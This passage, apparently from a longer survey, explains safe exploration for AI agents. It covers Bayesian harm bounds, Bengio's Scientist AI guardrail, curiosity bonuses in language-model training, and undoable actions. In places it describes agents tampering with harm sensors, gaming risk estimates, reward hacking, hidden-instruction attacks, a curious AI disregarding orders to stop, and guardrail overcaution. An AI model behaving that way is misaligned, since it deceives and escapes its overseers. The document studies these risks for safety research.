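When the true constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the agent finds a useful zone, without ever letting it fall below the true value. But a larger zone doesn't show that the estimate is still high enough, since an estimate that is too low also enlarges the zone. They suggest estimating the constant from existing data, though this can miss a steep change in a region without measurements.

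## A Bayesian bound on harm for general agents

Safe-set methods must describe the agent's options with a few numbers or as states on a map, and they need a limit on how sharply danger can change from one option to the next. An agent that writes software or plans laboratory work has no such map, and two of its actions may differ by a single word yet have very different consequences. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a form of caution for such agents that relies on competing explanations of the world instead of distances between actions.

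### A committee of theories

Ordinary training usually produces one model that fits the data, although many others may fit equally well. Bengio worries that such a model can be confidently wrong about the harm an untried action would do. He proposes that the agent instead keep a probability for every theory that might explain its observations. Shorter theories start with higher probabilities, as in AIXI, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

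Before acting, the agent searches for a plausible theory that predicts major harm, and it rejects the action if it finds one. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, a thorough search will always find at least one theory that rules out the action. ActSafe uses a similar kind of pessimism, but applies it to models of one machine rather than theories of the whole world.

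In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into theorems. They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm from any member can't be lower than the correct one, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right. But a committee that includes every conceivable theory will always have someone who exaggerates the danger, so the agent has to decide which members are plausible enough to count.

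### Independent observations

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the agent has a finite or countable list of distinct theories, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1, so after some number N of observations the true theory remains the most probable.

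For each proposed action, the agent finds the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability × probability of harm

This is the cautious theory. After N observations, the probability of harm under it is at least as high as under the true theory. If the two theories differ, the cautious one has a lower posterior probability, but the product of its posterior probability and its probability of harm is at least as high, so its probability of harm must be higher.

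The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and the agent can't tell when it has passed N. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.95 and predicts a 10 percent risk of harm, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and predicts certain harm. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted risk gives 0.095 for the false theory and 0.05 for the true one, so the agent picks the false theory and estimates the risk at 10 percent.

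### Dependent observations

An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent, and the true theory may never become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker fact. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior

They explain this by analogy with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, the chance that its price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. One divided by the posterior probability of the true theory behaves like such a price, because on average it doesn't rise when the true theory generates the data.

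The agent therefore ranks the theories by posterior and makes a shortlist of those for which

posterior of the theory ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all more probable theories)

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist. In that case, the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the shortlist is an upper limit on the true probability, for every action and at every step. The theorem does not require the observations to be independent or the theories to be distinct, but the true theory must have a prior above zero.

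### Three theories about a pump

Suppose an agent that runs a heating plant is deciding whether to restart a pump, and it rejects any action with more than a 10 percent risk of harm. It began with three equally likely theories, and its observations have led to these posteriors.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of harm from restarting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is sound | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
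| A seal is worn | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| The casing is cracked | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 5.1 percent, so an agent that uses the average restarts the pump. An agent that follows the rule for independent data uses the worn-seal theory, which has the largest product, and rejects the restart because the risk under that theory is 30 percent.

With δ at 5 percent, the shortlist rule requires α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. At 0.016, the shortlist includes all three theories, the estimated risk is 90 percent, and the agent leaves the pump off. At 0.1, it includes only the first theory, and the estimate drops to 1 percent. If α is too high, the rule is less cautious than the average.

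Suppose the agent first runs a harmless pressure test. The result has a probability of 0.8 if the pump is sound and 0.1 under each of the other theories. The posteriors become about 0.986, 0.011 and 0.003. Even with α at 0.016, only the theory that the pump is sound remains on the shortlist, so the agent may restart the pump.

If all three theories had predicted the same result for every permitted test, the posteriors would never have changed, and the agent would have left a sound pump off forever.

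### How the bound resembles a safe set

The actions that pass the test form a safe set, which can grow as evidence rules out theories. SafeOpt uses a kernel to infer the safety of one setting from results at neighbouring settings. Here the agent uses its posterior over theories instead, so the result of one action can inform its estimate for another even when the two have nothing obvious in common, such as a pressure test and a restart. The theorems assume no smoothness between actions.

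An agent of this kind could cross a gap that stops SafeOpt. On the machine with eleven settings, it could jump from setting 5 to setting 10 if setting 10 was safe under every theory still on its shortlist. This requires the shortlist to exclude the second machine, which gives the same readings up to setting 5 but is dangerous at setting 10. Otherwise the agent has to stay where it is, as SafeOpt does. The agent's prior therefore has to provide the knowledge that SafeOpt gets from the Lipschitz constant.

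The designer also has to choose α without knowing the prior probability of the true theory, much as a SafeOpt user has to guess the RKHS norm. The safe set can also shrink, because a theory that dropped off the shortlist can return when new evidence favours it, and the agent must then reject actions it used to allow.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each either present or absent. A hidden list, chosen at random for each episode, determines which features count. An arm's average reward is how many of the features on the list it has, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories.

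The machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to put reward and safety in conflict, as when a company's profits depend on something dangerous. The agent makes at most 25 pulls, choosing partly at random but favouring arms with high expected rewards. A guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, and the episode also ends if no arm remains.

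The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each rule and several limits.

| Rejection rule | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the true theory, which a real agent could not know | Almost none at low limits, many at 10 percent | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average risk over the posterior | None at low limits, many at higher ones | Moderate |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few | Low |
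| Shortlist, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |
| Largest product (the rule for independent data) | Few | Low |

A 10 percent limit doesn't prevent explosions even when the agent has perfect knowledge, because the limit applies to each pull separately. An agent that took a 10 percent risk on each of the 25 pulls would have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

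The equal priors explain much of the caution. Before the first pull, the risk that an arm with five features will explode is about 14 percent averaged over all the theories, but about 81 percent under a theory in which all five features count. The largest-product rule picks such a theory because multiplying by equal posteriors doesn't change the ranking. The shortlist rule does too when α is low enough to include every theory. With α at 0.1, however, the first shortlist contains only ten of the 1,024 theories, and the choice of ten is arbitrary because all are equally probable.

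To keep the chance of failure below 5 percent, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. At a limit of 10 percent, an agent that meets the theorem's condition can start only with an arm that has at most two features. About 57 percent of episodes have no such arm and end before the first pull.

Bengio and colleagues also compared the shortlist's estimates with the true risks, using an agent that pulled arms at random with no guardrail. The estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was high, they were usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, and the good overall result came from less dangerous arms. A guardrail that is accurate on average can therefore still underestimate the risk of dangerous actions.

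The experiment is a fair test of how the rules trade reward for safety, but it avoids the hardest problems because the true theory is always on the list, harm has an exact definition, and a computer can calculate every posterior exactly.

### Is the true theory on the list?

If the true theory is not among those the agent considers, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the agent considers only two theories, say that heads comes up 60 percent of the time or 40 percent. The agent will swing infinitely often between being nearly certain of one theory and nearly certain of the other.

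They reply that with independent data, the probability at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can be close to the truth on everyday events and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

In his essay, Bengio recommends a very broad list of theories, including any that a computer program could express. He would also have the AI read the scientific literature so that it doesn't miss a danger that a plausible human theory predicts. But a longer list leaves less prior weight for each theory. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³² to keep the chance of failure below 5 percent. The shortlist could then be enormous, and some theory on it might predict harm from almost any action.

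Full theories of the world would also be too large to compare. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as an open problem, looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong without a theory of everything.

### What counts as harm

In the theorems, harm is a yes-or-no event whose probability each theory can calculate. Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language and let the AI weigh all plausible interpretations, so that an action would fail if it was harmful under any of them. He doesn't want people to label examples of harm, because a system could generalize too narrowly from them. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of the data about harm to future work.

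They do analyse one way such data can mislead. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour the correct one. If the agent disables a sensor, the evidence will begin to favour the wrong one.

The proposed solution is to keep α low enough that both theories stay on the shortlist while the sensors work. If tampering is harmful under the correct theory, the agent will reject the first attempt. This protection has to work the first time because a successful attempt would produce evidence against that theory.

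### Approximate posteriors

No computer can calculate exact posteriors over so many theories. Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and he expects the estimates to improve with more computing power. The agent could also spend extra computing time on a difficult decision.

He considers some errors much worse than others. If the network wrongly treats a false theory as plausible, the agent may reject a safe action, but if the network misses a plausible theory, the agent may be confidently wrong about harm. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal the second error, because the network almost never produces the missing theory.

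To find missing theories, Bengio would apply exploration methods from reinforcement learning to hypotheses instead of real-world actions. An AI could then be curious about explanations without doing anything dangerous. This search can uncover an overlooked danger or rule out a theory that conflicts with existing data. It can't distinguish between two theories that fit all the existing data equally well, such as those about the pump when there is no useful pressure test.

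The agent proposing actions could also learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that it hasn't, but they have no solution yet.

### When caution blocks the experiment

Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action will cause harm. If the agent can refute such a theory only by taking the action, it will never do so. Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, as Mentee's mentor does.

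Some overcaution is unavoidable in general. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for guards on language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often this would matter in practice.

### The Scientist AI programme

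The research plan *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) combines this caution with a search for information. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One network would generate theories and another would estimate probabilities from them.

The system would also propose experiments for people to carry out to help decide between competing theories. It would propose an experiment more often if the result was likely to give more information. The designers would train another network on imagined experiments to estimate this information gain quickly. For each imagined experiment, the system would draw a theory from the posterior and then an outcome that the theory predicts.

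The Scientist AI would also screen these proposals. It would estimate the probability that an experiment violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the experiment if that probability was too high. The system would thus be a curious agent confined to a safe set. Because it might tamper with its sources of information, the plan would also exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

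The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted AI.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

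The programme's theory has since changed in a way that matters for caution. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a guardrail that withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ a chosen threshold

where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The comparison assumes that withholding is the safer option, and the researchers say that cases where inaction is dangerous need separate analysis.

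This rule averages the estimated risk over the theories rather than using the estimate from the worst plausible theory. In the pump example, the average risk of restarting is 5.1 percent. If the risk of leaving the pump off is 1 percent, restarting raises the log-odds by about 1.7. A threshold of 2 would allow the restart, even though the risk is 90 percent under one of the three theories. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold, but the rule is closer to the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment than to the shortlist.

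Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It limits the probability of this to

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training could raise the share to at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, but they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

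The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, so it offers little protection for experiments chosen for their information gain.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It sets out requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to test their assumptions about language and to find an efficient way to approximate the posterior. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

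## Curiosity in language-model agents

Language-model agents write code, browse websites and call tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, where rewards are as scarce as they are for agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that usually only the final answer earns a reward. The model must therefore find a long chain of correct steps before it can learn much. Several research groups now add exploration bonuses for this reason.

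### Bonuses for unusual answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that surprise the model itself. As it writes, a language model gives a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The bonus B is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens it wrote, and the total reward is

task reward + ω × min( |task reward| / κ, α × B )

where ω is the weight of the bonus, α sets its scale, and κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose κ is 3, α and ω are 1, and answers earn 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. A correct answer with a B of 0.2 then earns 1.20 in total, and one with a B of 0.5 reaches the cap and earns 1.33. Wrong answers with the same values earn −0.80 and −0.67. The model gains most from unusual correct answers and loses most from confident mistakes, and the cap ensures that no wrong answer ever pays.

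Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a curiosity bonus. The bonus raised the model's average score on four sets of problems from 48.2 to 50.6 percent, but only when they switched it off abruptly partway through training. When they kept it at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2 percent and the randomness of the model's answers kept fluctuating. A second bonus, based on disagreement between 16 estimates of the expected reward, raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 percent under a different training algorithm.

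Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They average these into one vector h for each answer and compare it with the vectors h₁, h₂ and so on of other answers:

novelty = hᵀ ( λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + … )⁻¹ h

Here λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. For example, with two-dimensional vectors, λ = 1 and (1, 0) as the only earlier answer, a repeat of that answer would score 0.5 and the answer (0, 1) would score 1. Up to a scale factor, the score is the variance of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

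A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus needed 80 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, to match an ordinarily trained copy given 256. Ordinary training also made the model worse than the untrained original when both had many attempts, and the bonus prevented this.

Tuyls and colleagues also used novelty to choose which finished answers to check. This did not help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse. It also stopped helping when the answers were generated with a lot of randomness, probably because incoherent text looks novel, as static does in the noisy-television problem.

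A system can explore without acting by choosing among finished candidates. In a test on computer-generated proteins, a random search checked an average of 240.3 candidates to find a plausible one, while a novelty-based search checked 6.7. Software judged plausibility, so the test didn't require making any proteins.

### Repetition and tool calls

Agents that act over many steps often get stuck in loops. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalise any step whose result the agent has already seen in the same episode:

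bonus = −γ if the new observation matches an earlier one, and 0 otherwise

They set γ, the penalty for each repeat, to one fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeats cancel half of that reward. They penalized repetition instead of rewarding novelty because a reward for novelty could make the agent drift into varied but irrelevant behaviour.

Researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Their agent took repetitive steps 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for an agent trained with an established method, and its episodes averaged 22 steps instead of 32. It completed 94.0 percent of tasks, while the published figure for the other method is 86.7 percent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their agent also succeeded more often, but its share of repetitive steps was only slightly lower, at 40.8 percent compared with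 43.3 percent.

The penalty for repeated observations can discourage safe behavior. An agent that undoes a change and checks the result may see exactly what it saw before and be penalized for the repeat. It receives the same penalty for rereading a file before deleting it.

Other developers reward activity directly. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a reward of 0.1 per valid tool call, up to a total of 1, alongside 1 for success and −1 for failure. The cap discourages pointless calls because a failed run totals at most 0, while a successful run totals at least 1. But a call that deletes a file earns as much as one that reads it. *ScreenExplorer* (2025) describes an agent that explores graphical interfaces and receives several exploration rewards. The reward based on a learned model of the interface mattered most.

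These experiments show that exploration bonuses can improve small models. They measure accuracy, success and wasted steps in settings where a bad attempt does no lasting damage, so they provide little evidence about harm.

Too little exploration can also be unsafe. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models learned to move through small grid worlds where the reward they observed left out some penalties. In one world, the models headed straight for the visible reward and never discovered the safe path around a penalised tile. Increasing their size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not fix this.

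### Information as a means to an end

An agent can seek information without a curiosity bonus. Suppose an agent has to change a setting, and two configuration files are equally likely to be the one in use. Editing the right file gives a reward of 10, editing the wrong one gives nothing, and checking first subtracts 1 from the reward. The agent can expect 5 if it guesses and 9 if it checks, so it checks, even though its reward function has no term for information. The information is instrumental, meaning it helps the agent achieve something else.

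Now suppose the only way to check is to restart a server that 500 people are using. If the agent's reward doesn't account for the disruption, its calculation is the same. The agent has no curiosity bonus to remove or cap, but a limit on its actions would stop the restart whatever its reason.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could investigate the unknown without enjoying discovery. People's enjoyment of discovery leads them to investigate things with no obvious use, such as a patch of discoloured soil that might hide treasure. An AI could instead notice that such investigations have sometimes been useful and adopt a policy of making them whenever they take little effort. The supplement compares adding a delight in discovery to taking a drug that makes opening car doors pleasurable,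 even though people already open them to get into the car.

They consider this kind of calculation the most likely route for a superintelligence, but not a certain one, because an AI rewarded for exploring early in training might develop something like a drive of its own. Their prediction about superintelligence is speculative, but the basic point is ordinary decision theory. For instance, Cohen and colleagues' Bayes-optimal agent tried an unknown action only because it expected more reward.

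The distinction between instrumental and intrinsic curiosity matters to designers because the two kinds of agent stop exploring at different points. An agent that explores only for instrumental reasons stops when more information wouldn't improve its choices enough to justify gathering it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants the tastiest cheesecake, tests every plausible recipe for a million years and then makes the best one forever. An agent with an intrinsic drive to explore may keep investigating things irrelevant to its task. Removing the exploration bonus therefore prevents irrelevant experiments, but the agent may still need to run many relevant ones if its task is hard.

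### Would curiosity make an AI safer?

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this approach to programming a moral code, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

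Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, study people in tanks, or learn all it wanted about them and move on. Under some mathematical definitions of complexity, random noise would interest it more than people. Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably train the intended kind of curiosity, since many different goals would produce the same curious-looking behaviour in training. Unlike an AI that follows orders, one that only follows its curiosity would have no reason to stop an experiment when told to.

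Musk identifies a real incentive, because an agent that wants to keep learning has a reason to preserve its sources of information. Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent avoids traps for this reason. But the incentive protects people only as objects of study, and only while they remain more informative than whatever could replace them. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* calls the proposal actively harmful.

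### The ingredients of a safe set

To see how far safe-set methods apply, suppose an agent has to free up space on an unfamiliar server. It can list folders and read, rename and delete files.

The domain would be the list of commands the agent may consider. SafeOpt needs a finite list, but an agent could type an unlimited number of commands. A designer can shorten the list by offering only certain tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, catalogued 536 tools from 20 servers and gave each a draft label for how easily its effects could be undone. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. How easily a call can be undone also depends on its arguments, so they added rules for particular forms of a call.

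Similarity between actions is harder to define. Consider two commands that differ by one space:

- `rm -r /tmp/old*` deletes everything in the temporary folder whose name begins with "old".
- `rm -r /tmp/old *` deletes one item called "old" and everything visible in the folder where the agent is working.

Suppose two commands differ by one character, the first would delete 3 files and the second 40,000, and the limit is 10. If distance is the number of characters changed, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 39,997 files per character. The first command is 7 files below the limit, so it can be used to certify only commands within about 0.0002 characters of it. No other command is that close, because any change is at least one character.

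A learned measure of similarity might do better, but Dai and colleagues found that one such measure failed to separate different chains of mathematical reasoning. When they first tried to count how often the model used each kind of reasoning, most answers fell into the same few groups. Such an error makes a novelty bonus less useful, but in a safety test it could certify an unsafe command. Comparing the effects of commands is more promising. If the agent first lists the files that each pattern matches, a pattern that matches 3 files is easy to tell from one that matches 40,000. The Bayesian bound on harm needs no distance measure because it relies on theories of what each command would do.

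The safety measure could be the number of files lost beyond recovery. But this number gives no early warning. A quadrotor may wobble before it crashes, whereas a folder shows no sign of strain before the agent deletes it. The count also treats a temporary file and the only copy of a thesis as equal. Waghmare and Sufi use classes that people assign in advance instead of a quantity that the agent learns by trial:

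| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Impossible, as when outsiders have read a message | Never act without approval |

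The safe seed would consist of read-only commands. Commands that seem read-only still need checking, because a database query that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data. One browser tool for searching a page can also save its results to a file, and an AI assistant missed this option when it recommended labeling the tool "no effect". Reading can also lead to harm if the agent later sends the contents of a private file to a website.

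According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can undo a change only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has learned from what it has changed. A program can always erase what the agent has learned by cutting text from the model's working memory, but it can reverse only some changes to the world.

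### Reading, renaming and deleting

The agent finds a large folder called "archive". It estimates a 20 percent chance that a running service needs the folder, and it has three ways to find out. It could read the service's configuration file, which would mention the folder with probability 0.9 if the service needs it and 0.1 if not. It could also rename the folder, or delete it, and see whether the service fails.

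| Experiment | Expected information gain (bits) | Result if the service needs the folder | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | 0.36 | No change | Not needed |
| Rename the folder | 0.72 | Service stops for a while | Restore the old name |
| Delete the folder | 0.72 | Service stops and data are lost | None without a backup |

An agent that maximises information gain is indifferent between renaming and deleting, because both answer the question. An agent rewarded for free space prefers deleting, because it learns just as much and completes its task. Neither agent has a reason to read the configuration file first unless reading it uses fewer resources or the agent is penalised for losing data.

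A confined agent would read the file first. If the file doesn't mention the folder, the chance that the service needs it falls from 20 percent to about 2.7 percent. If it does, the chance rises to about 69 percent. The agent might then rename the folder, but Waghmare and Sufi count effects on availability as hard to recover from, so it would have to ask before risking an interruption to the service. A safety method like GoOSE could organise this process by treating the deletion as a suggestion and looking for safe readings that would settle whether to allow it.

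Renaming a folder is reversible only while nothing else changes. If the service creates a new "archive" folder and saves data there, restoring the old name could overwrite that data.

### Tests of undoing

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on text files. An agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and a program then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the changes kept that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

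They found similar problems with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. The standard command for undoing the latest commit, or saved version, worked in ordinary cases. But if a colleague had since added another commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. Closing a browser tab was also hard to classify. In the tested versions, Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box when the tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor.

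These small tests show that a way back can exist when an agent acts but disappear before the agent needs it. SafeMDP has the same weakness if water fills the gully. The tests used purpose-made files and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undoing fails.

Another approach is to work out how to undo an action before taking it. The system in *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse a proposed action and shows the sequence to whoever must approve the action. The sequence may not work, because the system doesn't fully simulate the state after the action. *POLAR* also describes two earlier systems. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo.

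An agent that forgets a failed attempt may repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state of the world while keeping a lesson about what went wrong.

The largest reported benefit of undoing actions comes from agents much simpler than language-model agents. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), agents that could roll back their actions in two small simulated tasks had over 99 percent fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions than ordinary learners, and earned 55 to 66 percent more reward. Estimating which actions were reversible did harm when agents could not roll back. A simulator can restore any earlier state exactly, so the result is weak evidence about how well undoing would work on a server that other people are using.

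### The cost of asking

An agent that asks for approval before every doubtful action may be safe but tiresome to use. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their main rule, which also covers private data being sent out after the agent has read it, would have required 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without one.

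Other runs contained hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. In 29 of these, the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. Their rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Nobody reran the agents, so the figures don't show whether a person would have refused the action or what the agent would have done next.

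The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, agreeing with the draft label in 75 cases and choosing a more severe class in 67. A safe set built from the draft labels could therefore include actions that a second review would exclude.

### Abstaining with limited losses

An agent could also decide when to abstain, for example by acting only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. This requires a calibrated model, and training can destroy calibration. Early in ordinary training, Dai and colleagues' model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually vanished, after which a confidence threshold would have blocked right and wrong answers alike. With the bonus for surprising answers, the difference lasted throughout training. The test covered only mathematics, but it suggests that a curiosity bonus could make a confidence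 threshold more useful.

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a related theoretical question about scalable oversight, which means judging AI behaviour that people can't reliably judge unaided. AISI asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and says it knows of no earlier work on this.

A system can avoid every unsafe answer by always abstaining, but it then loses the value of the questions it could have answered well. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions, each worth 1 if answered well. If it abstains on all of them, its regret is 1,000. If it abstains on 100 and answers the rest well, its regret is 100. It is hard to guarantee the smaller regret without knowing beforehand which questions are dangerous. AISI also points out that abstention removes difficult cases from the training data,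 so the system may never learn to handle them.

AISI separately asks for an algorithm whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero even if the environment contains traps and is not among those the algorithm considers. Plaut and colleagues allow for traps, but their agent has a mentor and knows which class of policies includes the mentor's. AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test. These are hard for the same reason as the two deletion commands, since a password with one wrong character fails as completely as any other wrong password.
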